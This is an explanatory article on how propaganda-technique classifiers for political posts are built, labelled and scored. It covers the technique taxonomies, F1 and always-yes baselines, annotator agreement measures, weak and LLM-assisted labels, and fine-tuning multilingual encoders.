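# Automated detection of propaganda techniques in political social media posts, and how reliable it is

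## What is a propaganda technique, and what does a detector report?

Automated detection of propaganda techniques is a branch of natural language processing. A program takes a text, such as a politician's post on X or Telegram, and labels the rhetorical devices it detects from a fixed list, such as loaded language, name calling and doubt. Some programs also mark the exact words. Current work began with news articles around 2019 and has since spread to diplomats' tweets, memes, parliamentary debates and Telegram posts. Researchers want to use these programs to count the techniques politicians use, and developers build them into tools that flag individual texts for readers. Both groups need to know what the labels mean and how often they are wrong.

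Researchers call the fixed list a taxonomy and each device on it a technique. Different papers use "propaganda technique", "persuasion technique" or "manipulation technique" to mean much the same thing.

### From propaganda to a list of techniques

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American group of social scientists and journalists that began work in 1937, defined propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" of other people toward predetermined ends. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition and identifies its two elements as trying to influence opinion and doing so on purpose. Software has trouble detecting purpose because posts seldom state it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, gives four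 marks of propaganda: a persuasive function, a sizable audience, the agenda of a specific group, and faulty reasoning or emotional appeal. A program that has only the words of a post has decent evidence of faulty reasoning or emotional appeal, but little evidence of the other three marks.

A propaganda technique is a kind of wording or argument that a person can identify in a text without knowing who wrote it or why. The label covers less than the word "propaganda" suggests and doesn't, for example, indicate whether a claim is true. In their annotation guidelines, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) warn annotators not to confuse labelling with fact-checking, since a true claim can still contain a technique. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 23 techniques in those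 guidelines with 48 strategies found in fact-checked misinformation. Twenty techniques have some counterpart among the strategies, but only 13 have a direct one, partly because misinformation often fakes or degrades evidence as well as using rhetoric.

Lists of propaganda techniques are much older than the software that detects them. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' newsletter essay *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) named seven devices and attributed their power to emotion rather than reason. Propaganda Critic's *What is Propaganda Analysis?*, a web page inspired by the institute's work, lists them as name calling, glittering generality, transfer, testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and band wagon. Computing papers usually credit the seven to a 1939 work by Clyde Miller, one of the institute's founders, but Sproule's *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (2001)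 traced them to an unsigned article in the institute's bulletin of November 1937.

Later lists were longer. Da San Martino and colleagues found at least 24 techniques in one handbook and 69 on Wikipedia, and in 2019 cut these down to 18. They kept a technique only if it occurs in journalism and a reader can judge it from the text alone. The second rule removed card stacking, one of the original seven, because a reader can't tell that a writer has left out inconvenient facts without checking other sources. As a result, no classifier trained on this taxonomy can report selective omission, which is surely one of the more common ways to mislead.

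The 18 techniques were very unevenly spread. Of the 7,485 instances labelled in 451 news articles, 2,547 were loaded language and only 15 were straw man. Da San Martino and colleagues therefore shortened the list to 14 for SemEval-2020, a research competition (a "shared task") in which teams run their systems on the same hidden test data. The shorter list merges straw man and red herring into whataboutism, combines bandwagon with comparisons to Hitler, and omits deliberate vagueness.

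In *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) expanded the earlier list of 18 techniques to 23, in six groups. They added appeal to values, appeal to time, questioning the reputation and consequential oversimplification (the slippery slope). They also split whataboutism in two, making the charge of hypocrisy a separate technique. In *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) added false equivalence and appeal to pity, bringing the total to 25.

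| Group | What the text does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person, group or activity instead of the topic | Name calling, guilt by association, doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
| Justification | Supports a statement with an appeal | Flag waving; appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the topic | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism, appeal to pity |
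| Simplification | Cuts down causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, conversation killer, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Uses emotive, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

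This is the most widely reused family of lists, but there are others. Piskorski and colleagues mention a 15-technique version for diplomats' tweets and a 22-technique version for memes, which includes two techniques that apply only to images. A detector's score on one list is a poor guide to its score on another, since a longer list with more rare techniques is a harder test.

### Five techniques and their borders

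Loaded language is the use of words with strong emotional implications, positive or negative, to influence the audience. Annotators mark the span, the exact stretch of words in which the technique occurs. In the invented post "They are butchering our hospitals," the span is "butchering" alone. Piskorski and colleagues allow a longer span only if each extra word adds emotional load.

Name calling puts a label on someone, usually an insult, though a flattering label counts too. In "The vultures on the council meet again tonight", the name-calling span is "vultures". The technique is in effect loaded language aimed at a subject, so the two are often hard to tell apart. In "The vultures voted to gut the clinic", the noun is name calling and the verb is loaded language. "Their vulture budget" is harder to classify because the label applies to an object. The 2023 guidelines refer to labels for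 an individual or a group, while Piskorski and colleagues, in their paper of the same year, include objects and activities. Using the six broader groups instead of the 25 techniques doesn't solve the problem, because name calling belongs to attack on reputation and loaded language to manipulative wording.

Doubt means questioning the credibility or quality of someone or something instead of arguing about the topic, as in "Lind has never run a government department. Is she ready for the finance ministry?" By this definition, asking how Lind would pay for a tax cut isn't doubt, because the question is about the topic itself. A similar technique, questioning the reputation, targets moral character rather than competence or credibility, so "Lind has lied to this town for years" is an example of that instead. However, the guidelines also describe questioning the reputation as a specific type of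 doubt. The lists of 18 and 14 techniques had no separate entry for it, so "doubt" in older data probably includes some posts that annotators would now label as questioning the reputation.

Slogans are brief, striking phrases, such as "Fund care, not cuts!" They may contain labels and stereotypes, so they overlap with other techniques almost by definition. The guidelines list "Make America great again" as an example of a slogan, and the same phrase combined with a demand for tighter immigration laws as an example of flag waving.

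Appeal to values supports an idea by tying it to something the audience values, such as liberty, fairness, religion or tradition. In the invented example "A free country lets parents choose the school. Vote no on Measure 4", the span covers both the value and the conclusion it supports. If the value word only modifies a noun, as in "our fair, democratic budget", it counts as loaded language under the guidelines. The idea being justified must be present but may be implicit, which leaves much to the annotator's judgment in a twenty-word post.

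These techniques also differ in length. In the 2019 news corpus, spans of loaded language, name calling and slogans averaged about 25 characters, and spans of doubt averaged 123, longer than the average sentence. Da San Martino and colleagues observe that spans of doubt often contain name calling or loaded language. Most taxonomies therefore let several labels apply to the same words.

### Three tasks, one post

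Take another invented post: "Lind's vultures butchered our hospitals. Can anyone trust her with the schools? Fund care, not cuts!"

Detection means deciding whether a text contains any technique at all, and the correct output here is "yes". Technique classification means deciding which techniques the text contains, and the correct output here is the set of name calling, loaded language, doubt and slogans. Span identification means finding where each technique occurs. The correct spans here are "vultures", "butchered", the whole question about the schools, and the closing slogan. A program that marks "butchered our hospitals" instead of "butchered" has found the right place but the wrong boundaries, and the SemEval-2020 scoring gives partial credit for such overlaps.

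Detection is by far the easiest of the three, and a high score on it doesn't show that a program can do the others well. A program could answer "yes" to this post because of the exclamation mark.

The difficulty of technique classification also depends on what the system is given. In SemEval-2020, systems had to name the technique in a span that humans had already marked. In the 2025 Slavic task, they received whole paragraphs, and the correct set of techniques could be empty. A system that is given the word "butchered" and told that some technique is present has a much easier task than one that is given a raw post.

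*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences in a web page, shows the propaganda technique detected in a sentence when the user hovers over it, and lists all the detected techniques at the side. Each pair of sentence and technique has a confidence score, and the tool displays the label only if the score is above a threshold that the user sets with a slider. Raising the threshold usually removes more wrong highlights than correct ones, but it removes some correct ones too.

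### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its labels with gold labels, the final labels that human annotators settled on. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy is misleading for rare techniques because, if 2% of posts contain a slogan, a program that never reports one is right 98% of the time.

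The table below scores an imaginary classifier on 1,000 posts and three techniques.

| | True cases | Labels assigned | Correct labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Always-yes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 400 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Doubt | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Slogans | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| All decisions pooled (micro) | 520 | 496 | 344 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
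| Plain average (macro) | | | | | | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before computing the score, so loaded language dominates it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so slogans, with 20 cases, count as much as loaded language with 400. The same classifier can therefore be reported as scoring 0.68 on micro-F1 or 0.47 on macro-F1.

In practice, the browser tool's classifier shows an equally wide gap, averaging a micro-F1 of 0.42 and a macro-F1 of 0.24 over 23 techniques and nine languages. The gap arises because some techniques are labelled much more often than others. According to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024), loaded language made up 22% of all labels in the training data of the 2023 SemEval competition, name calling 16% and doubt 13%, compared with 3% for slogans and 2% for appeal to values. The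 first three techniques therefore supply about half of the labels that are pooled in a micro-F1 score.

F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. A classifier with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.35 has an F1 of 0.50, and so does one with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.90. The first misses most cases but is seldom wrong when it flags one, while the second finds nearly all of them but most of its flags are false alarms.

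### The always-yes score

An F1 score means little until one knows what a trivial rule would get on the same data. The natural rule for comparison gives the label to every text. Suppose a share p of the texts are true cases. The rule misses none of them, so its recall is 1. Of the labels it hands out, a share p are correct, so its precision is p. Putting both into the formula gives

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p/(1+p).

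If 75% of texts are positive, that is 1.5/1.75, or 0.86. If 3.6% are, it is 0.072/1.036, or 0.07.

In the 2025 Slavic task, 444 of the 590 Russian test paragraphs contained at least one technique, so a rule that answers yes to every paragraph scores 0.86 on detection. The best competing system scored 0.87, which is hardly evidence that it had learned anything. Only 157 of the 487 Slovene paragraphs contained a technique, and there the best system scored 0.86 against 0.49 for the always-yes rule, so it had learned a good deal about where techniques occur.

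For a rare technique, a low F1 can still be well above the always-yes score. In the table above, doubt has a much lower F1 than loaded language, but its F1 is more than twice its always-yes score, while the F1 for loaded language is only about 1.3 times its own. However, the always-yes score is easy to beat when a technique is rare. If a technique occurs in 3.6% of posts, a classifier with precision and recall of 0.30 has an F1 more than four times the always-yes score, yet seven of every ten posts it flags don't contain the technique.

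## How are posts labelled, and how often do annotators agree?

Precision, recall and F1 are only as reliable as the gold labels used to calculate them. A few people assign these labels by reading posts against a list of definitions, and two trained annotators often label the same post differently. This disagreement limits what a classifier can learn from the labels and affects how to interpret its score.

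### From guidelines to gold labels

*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical annotation campaign. Annotators labelled 222 documents with the 25-technique taxonomy, including Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and 90 documents from Russian Telegram channels. Each language had at least two annotators, a curator and a coordinator, all native speakers who had done similar work before.

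The teams received written guidelines and attended live training sessions. Two annotators then marked spans in every document, with extra meetings to discuss unclear cases. The curator checked the spans against the guidelines and corrected them where necessary, and this version became the gold labels. The language teams also met regularly to keep their labels consistent across languages. To label whole sentences, the researchers gave each sentence the labels of the spans in it, and the same method works for whole posts.

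Two annotators could disagree about the invented post from the previous section, "Lind's vultures butchered our hospitals. Can anyone trust her with the schools? Fund care, not cuts!" One might mark "vultures", "butchered" and the slogan, while the other marks "butchered our hospitals" and the question about the schools. The curator then has to decide whether the question counts as doubt, whether "vultures" is name calling, and where the loaded language ends. If the published dataset contains only the curator's version, its users can't tell that the annotators disagreed about nearly everything in the post.

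The annotators in the Slavic campaign had the most trouble with techniques that depend on context. A reader can spot loaded language from a single word, but has to remember what the opponent actually said to spot a straw man. Spotting whataboutism or a red herring requires noticing that the topic has changed without good reason. False equivalence, oversimplification and deliberate vagueness were also hard to identify. Short posts presumably make this worse, since many reply to something the annotator can't see.

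### Correcting for chance

Suppose two annotators independently check 100 posts for the technique "doubt". Both mark it on 10 posts, neither marks it on 70, and each marks it on 10 that the other does not. They agree on 80 posts, so their raw agreement is 80%.

That figure is flattering, because two people who rarely use a label will agree on most posts whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, then

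kappa = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

Each annotator in the example marks doubt on 20% of the posts. If they did so at random, both would mark a given post with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Since the observed agreement is 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the annotators disagree systematically.

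Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare techniques. Suppose two annotators check 100 posts for slogans. Both mark the same one post, each marks two more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 95. Their raw agreement is 96%, but kappa is only 0.31.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. In the doubt example, the annotators disagree on 20 posts, so D<sub>o</sub> is 0.20. Of their 200 decisions, 40 were "doubt" and 160 were "no doubt". D<sub>e</sub> is the probability that two of these decisions drawn at random differ, which is 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199) = 0.322, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.322 = 0.378. Alpha is approximately equal to kappa when there are two annotators and no missing labels. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, calls them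 mathematically equivalent in this case, but the example shows a slight difference, which is too small to matter here. Researchers often prefer alpha because it can handle more than two annotators, as well as texts that some annotators skipped.

Papers often describe these values as "fair", "moderate" or "substantial". James points out that researchers don't all accept the cut-offs for these words, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. With only 100 posts, a rough 95% interval around the kappa of 0.375 runs from 0.13 to 0.62, which ranges from very poor to fairly good agreement.

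If we treat the first annotator's labels in the example as the gold labels and the second annotator as a classifier, the second annotator's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Answering yes for every one of the same posts would give an F1 of 0.33. A trained human can therefore get an F1 that would look mediocre for a classifier.

Spans need a different measure because kappa requires a fixed list of items that both annotators have judged, whereas annotators marking spans decide how many there are and where each one begins and ends. Researchers can compute an F1 between two annotators' spans, but if only exact matches count, "butchered" and "butchered our hospitals" count as a complete disagreement. Gamma, which Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, deals with this by first finding the best way to pair up the annotators' spans. It then penalises differences in position and label, and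 corrects the result for chance. Gamma has no standard scale, so a gamma of 0.34 isn't comparable to a kappa of 0.34.

### News articles and memes

For the first large news corpus, from 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues had four annotators label six articles independently as a trial. Agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.34 for the spans alone and 0.31 when the technique also had to match. The small gap suggests that the annotators mostly disagreed about which words to mark, and much less about which technique they showed. In response, the researchers had two annotators label each article independently, and then the annotators consolidated their labels into a final version.

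Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, reported much higher figures for memes, including an alpha of 0.83 for one annotator. That alpha measures the annotator's agreement with the consolidated labels, which the annotators had helped to produce, so it doesn't show how well two people agree when they work alone.

A later and much larger meme campaign used the same procedure with outsourced annotators and got worse results. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this campaign, in which two companies labelled 10,000 memes with 22 techniques. An expert in argumentation re-annotated 1,661 of them. The average kappa between individual annotators and the consolidated labels was between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the week. Between individual annotators and the expert, it was only 0.13 to 0.38. The consolidated labels matched the expert's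 better, at 0.46 to 0.61, so the discussion between annotators and consolidator seems to have improved the labels. Some of this improvement might be an artefact, though, if the expert could see the consolidated labels while re-annotating.

Bassi and colleagues also found that agreement between annotators was a poor guide to whether they were right, as judged by agreement with one expert. In weeks when annotators agreed more with each other, they didn't reliably agree more with the expert. Annotators can agree because they share a misunderstanding. If they followed a guideline to mark loaded language wherever they saw an exclamation mark, they would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be useless. Using one expert as the standard is also debatable for a task like this.

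The most common error was missing a technique. The expert added 1,102 techniques that the consolidated labels lacked, rejected 706 that they contained, and renamed 193. Together with the trial on news articles, this suggests that people find it harder to notice techniques than to name them. Feedback from the expert reduced wrong labels fairly quickly but did much less to reduce missed techniques. A classifier trained on such data will learn to miss techniques too, and if it correctly flags one that the annotators overlooked, this is scored as a false alarm.

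In multilingual annotation campaigns, annotators working in different languages, such as Polish and Russian, usually don't label the same articles, so ordinary agreement coefficients can't show whether they apply the definitions in the same way. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) studied a large multilingual annotation campaign on news articles and developed new measures for comparing annotators across languages. According to James, they found that traditional measures often fail in such settings.

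### Careful labels and cheap ones

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers use weak labels, which a program assigns by a simple rule. Maarouf, Bär and colleagues tested how much weak labels reduce accuracy in *HQP* (2023). They collected 30,000 English tweets about the Russia-Ukraine war and paid crowd workers to label each one as propaganda or not.

The researchers tested the labelling instructions on 100 tweets at a time and rewrote them three times, until agreement among three workers reached an alpha above 0.8. Two workers then labelled each batch of 100 tweets, including ten that the researchers had already labelled as a check. If a worker got more than two of those ten wrong, or if kappa between the two workers was 0.4 or lower, the researchers discarded the labels and had the batch labelled again. This happened to 7.5% of the batches. When the two workers disagreed about a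 tweet, one of the 25 best annotators decided.

The final kappa was 0.71, far above the figures for techniques in memes, partly because answering a yes-or-no question is easier than choosing among 22 techniques. Discarding the batches with low agreement also raises the average.

The workers who labelled HQP judged whether a tweet was deliberately designed to influence opinion, not whether it used particular techniques. Their guidelines explained which kinds of content about the war counted. One tweet calls for an end to Russian aggression, a closed sky over Ukraine and Russia's exclusion from the Security Council. Its label is "not propaganda", although an annotator working from a list of techniques would surely find slogans in it.

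For comparison, Maarouf and colleagues gave the same 30,000 tweets weak labels. A tweet counted as propaganda if someone had replied to it or quoted it with words that suggest an accusation, such as "russian" together with "propaganda". These labels matched the human ones on only 41% of the tweets, while labelling every tweet "not propaganda" would have matched on 85%.

The researchers then trained the same language models on different sets of labels and tested them on human-labelled tweets. The table shows the results for BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen propaganda tweet higher than a randomly chosen non-propaganda tweet, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

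| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Weak labels, same tweets | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Weak labels, 3.2 million other tweets | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| None (always-yes rule) | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The classifier trained on weak labels for the same tweets did no better on F1 than the always-yes rule. Its recall was nearly as high as that of the classifier trained on human labels, but about five out of six tweets it flagged weren't propaganda. Training on a hundred times as many weak labels helped only a little. When Maarouf and colleagues used a training method designed for small samples, 64 human labels were enough to beat the weak labels, and 512 gave an AUC of 0.80.

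The test labels came from the same annotation process as the human training labels, so the comparison favours classifiers that have learned these workers' idea of propaganda. But that bias alone can't easily explain an F1 score about the same as a classifier would get by labelling every tweet propaganda. Accusations in the replies are evidently a poor guide to whether careful readers would call a tweet propaganda, perhaps because people on both sides of a war constantly accuse each other of it.

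HQP comes with labels for 18 techniques, but these are weak labels too. A program assigned them by matching phrases in the tweets to techniques. Anyone who wants to train a technique classifier on HQP needs to have people label the tweets again.

### When a language model labels first

*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which annotators labelled the techniques in a sample of the tweets that HQP's workers had labelled as propaganda. In the first study, three annotators read 355 tweets and chose one of three broad groups for each, then the single most important technique. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then marked spans in the tweets and suggested a technique for each span. In the second study, three annotators saw these suggestions and again chose one group and one technique for the whole tweet.

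| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three chose the same technique | 48% | 90% |
| All three chose the same technique | 8% | 48% |
| Alpha, techniques | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Alpha, broad groups | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Average time per tweet | 152 seconds | 41 seconds |

The alpha of 0.12 is very low, partly because annotators had to name just one technique per tweet. The language model found at least two spans in over 90% of the tweets in which it found any, so annotators often had to choose among several techniques. Two people could agree on everything a tweet contained and still choose different labels. Letting annotators choose several labels would probably have produced better agreement.

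The suggestions may have made the annotators more accurate, or the annotators may have followed them just because they were there, which is called anchoring. Anchoring raises agreement whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so alpha is 1 even if three people all accept the same mistaken label.

Sahitaj and colleagues hid the model's overall label for each tweet from the annotators. They also replaced the most experienced annotator with a new one to reduce the effect of practice. But the annotators could still see the technique suggested for each span, which usually revealed the hidden label. In tweets with at least three spans, the first span's technique matched the overall label in 77% of cases. The annotators' majority choice matched the hidden label with a kappa of 0.84, which is slightly too high because the researchers used a prediction from the model as the human label when no two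 annotators agreed.

The first study also used a random sample of tweets, while the second used a sample balanced by the model's own overall labels. Two of the second study's annotators had already practised on the first sample. Most importantly, nobody labelled the second sample independently, so there is nothing to check the annotators' choices against. Either better accuracy or anchoring would produce the numbers in the table.

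Anchoring probably explains a good part of the increase. Annotators who had agreed unanimously on 8% of tweets did so on 48% when they all saw the same suggestions, and they took about a quarter as long. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too much on the model. But some of the improvement could be real. If annotators mostly fail by overlooking techniques, a tool that points to suspicious words should help them, though not with techniques the model also misses. The model found nothing in 94 of the tweets, and the researchers judged that about 30 of these contained fairly clear propaganda.

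An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could randomly assign tweets to annotators with and without suggestions, make some suggestions deliberately wrong, and compare both groups' labels with those of experts who saw no suggestions. If annotators usually accepted the wrong suggestions, higher agreement would be no reason to trust the labels. Until someone does this, a classifier's score against model-assisted labels partly measures how closely it matches the assisting model.

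### Different schemes and merged labels

Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, labelled tweets from HQP by what the writer wants to achieve. Their scheme has 17 labels in five groups, such as "Shift Blame and Justify Aggression" and "Confuse and Distract". To build it, five annotators described the intent of 300 tweets in their own words, GPT-4 clustered the descriptions, and the team discussed and refined the clusters.

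Alpha was 0.308 for the new intent-based scheme, compared with 0.594 for the technique-based scheme of Sahitaj and colleagues. Stähelin and colleagues conclude that techniques are easier to label consistently than intents. This is plausible, but the 0.594 probably comes from labels made with model suggestions, since it matches the alpha that Sahitaj and colleagues obtained for those labels. If so, the comparison is unfair to the intent scheme, because the technique scheme's alpha without suggestions was only 0.123. The evidence therefore doesn't settle which scheme people can apply more consistently.

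Stähelin and colleagues also merged the technique labels into six broader groups, including "no propaganda", which raised alpha to about 0.72. When four annotators re-labelled tweets directly with the six groups, alpha was 0.78, though they could see the earlier technique labels.

Merging techniques into groups hides some disagreement, because two annotators who chose different techniques from the same group now count as agreeing. How much it hides depends on how the groups are made. Sahitaj and colleagues based their three groups on the meaning of the techniques, and in the unassisted study merging raised alpha only from 0.12 to 0.21. The six groups came from an algorithm that used both how often labels occurred together on the same tweets and a statistical model of the annotators' errors. Such a method tends to group labels that annotators confuse, so a good part of the higher agreement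 results from how the groups were chosen.

Broad groups may still suit some studies. Researchers measuring how often politicians use emotional language don't need to separate loaded language from name calling, but those studying slogans can't use a group that also includes appeals to patriotism.

### Is disagreement error or ambiguity?

Most annotation campaigns treat disagreement as error. They assume that a post either uses the doubt technique or doesn't, and that annotators sometimes get it wrong because they are tired, careless or badly trained. They would fix this with better guidelines, more training and a curator. The results of Bassi and colleagues give this view some support, since wrong labels became less common after the expert explained the definitions.

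The other view is that many posts have more than one reasonable reading. Stähelin and colleagues describe a sarcastic tweet that asks whether Nazis are acceptable as long as they kill Russians and not Jews. Of the seven people who labelled its main intent, three chose delegitimising the opponent, two chose shifting blame and two chose distorting reality. The gold label is delegitimising the opponent, although four of the seven chose something else. James argues that for subjective tasks it may be better to keep all the answers, for example by recording that 43% of annotators chose a label, than to force a single correct answer on the data.

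Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend having the same annotators relabel the same texts after some time to find out why they disagree. If annotators contradict their own earlier labels, the labels are noisy. If they repeat their labels but still differ from each other, they probably have stable but different interpretations. Abercrombie and colleagues also found that language processing researchers rarely report this check.

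Another option is to look for groups of like-minded annotators. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of persuasion in online arguments, describes annotators who judged whether comments told a story. Their overall kappa was 0.40, but within two groups of annotators it was 0.50 and 0.61. The study takes this as evidence of real differences in perspective, but the annotators were grouped by how much they agreed, which raises agreement within groups even if the differences are mostly noise. Stronger evidence is that some annotators were consistently stricter than others across the whole dataset.

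Annotators probably disagree about propaganda techniques partly because they make mistakes and partly because the categories overlap. Missed labels are mostly mistakes, since an annotator who overlooked "butchered" would usually accept the correction. But annotators may also disagree about whether "Can anyone trust her with the schools?" is doubt or questioning the reputation, because the guidelines themselves describe one as a type of the other. More training might produce agreement in such cases, but only by teaching everyone the same arbitrary choice.

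The two views have different implications for how well a classifier can do. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue that a classifier can agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other, which many people assume is impossible. They cite real systems that have done this and add simulations of their own.

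If annotators disagree because they make mistakes, a classifier can agree with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other. Suppose every post has a correct yes-or-no answer, and each annotator independently gets 10% of posts wrong. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A perfect classifier agrees with each annotator 90% of the time. A real classifier can get close to 90% because random mistakes in the training data partly cancel out.

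If annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes, a classifier may be more accurate than its score suggests, because its correct answers are marked wrong wherever the gold label is wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes a formal version of this argument, in which accuracy against pooled human labels is a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound can fail if the classifier makes the same mistakes as the annotators, as it may well do if it was trained on labels from the same annotation campaign.

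If annotators disagree because posts are ambiguous, this limits the F1 a classifier can reach. In the earlier example, two annotators looked for doubt in 100 posts. Both marked it on 10 posts, and they disagreed on 20. If those 20 posts are truly ambiguous and the curator unpredictably labels half of them as doubt, the gold labels contain 20 cases of doubt. A classifier that gets all the clear posts right and guesses at random on the ambiguous ones will have an F1 of about 0.75. Its best strategy is to mark doubt on all 20, which gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. If the 20 disagreements were instead simple mistakes that the curator corrected, a classifier could reach an F1 of 1.

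A classifier could still score above 0.80 on the ambiguous posts if the curator's choices follow a pattern, such as labelling every rhetorical question as "doubt". It would then have learned the curator's habits, and its score would probably fall on posts that a different curator labelled.

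## How is a classifier trained on labelled posts?

Most technique classifiers are general language models that researchers have trained further on labelled posts, a step called fine-tuning. The original model has already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. Researchers often have only a few thousand labelled posts, so the model's knowledge of vocabulary and grammar comes almost entirely from the earlier training. During fine-tuning, it learns which wording goes with which label, and it also picks up the annotators' mistakes and habits.

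### One post, three scores

This example uses the invented post from the previous sections: "Lind's vultures butchered our hospitals. Can anyone trust her with the schools? Fund care, not cuts!" The classifier covers just three techniques (loaded language, slogans and doubt), and the post's gold labels include all three.

The program first splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. "Hospitals" might be a single token, while "butchered" might become "butcher" and "ed". Because it can use pieces, the program can process words that aren't on the list, such as new slang and misspellings. It then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token.

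These vectors go into an encoder, which changes each one to fit its context. A common choice is XLM-RoBERTa, which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. Its token list has 250,000 entries and covers 100 languages. The larger version has 24 layers and 550 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before and after it. The token "cuts" starts with the same vector in a post about hospital budgets and a post about film editing, but the two vectors are different by the last layer.

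Conneau and colleagues trained the encoder by hiding some of the tokens in over two terabytes of web text and having it predict them, which requires no human labelling. To fill the gap in "Fund care, not ___!", a model has to use the grammar, topic and rhythm of the phrase.

An encoder produces vectors, so researchers add a small output layer to turn them into labels. *Detecting Manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram* (Rahman and Rahman, 2025) describes a typical version. The layer takes the final vector of a marker at the start of the post, which depends on every token, and computes one number z for each technique. A sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), then converts each z into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier assigns a technique's label if its score reaches the threshold.

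| Technique | z | Score p | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.94 | 0.72 | yes | yes |
| Slogans | −0.36 | 0.41 | no | yes |
| Doubt | −1.99 | 0.12 | no | no |

The scores add up to 1.25. They don't have to add up to 1, because each is for a separate yes-or-no question. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier reports only loaded language. With 0.3, it also reports the slogan. It misses doubt at both thresholds, and one low enough to catch it, such as 0.1, would probably put the doubt label on many posts that don't contain any.

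### Why rare techniques vanish

During fine-tuning, a program compares the scores with the gold labels and calculates a loss, a number that is larger the worse the scores are. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy. For one technique in one post, let y be 1 if the gold labels include the technique and 0 if they don't. Then

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

In the example, y is 1 for all three techniques, so the losses are 0.33 for loaded language, 0.89 for slogans and 2.12 for doubt. The program averages such losses over a small batch of posts, changes the parameters slightly to lower the average, and moves on to the next batch.

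Fine-tuning has to change much of the pretrained encoder. Hromadka, Smolen and colleagues (2023), in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on news paragraphs labelled for 23 techniques and came first in six of the competition's nine languages. When they kept 80% of the pretrained layers fixed, micro-F1 on their development data fell from 0.49 to 0.36 and macro-F1 from 0.27 to 0.11.

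Binary cross-entropy works poorly for rare techniques. Suppose slogans occur in 2% of posts. A model that can't recognise slogans at all gets its lowest loss by giving every post a slogan score of 0.02. Its average loss is about 0.10, compared with 0.69 if it gave every post 0.5, so training quickly pushes all the slogan scores down.

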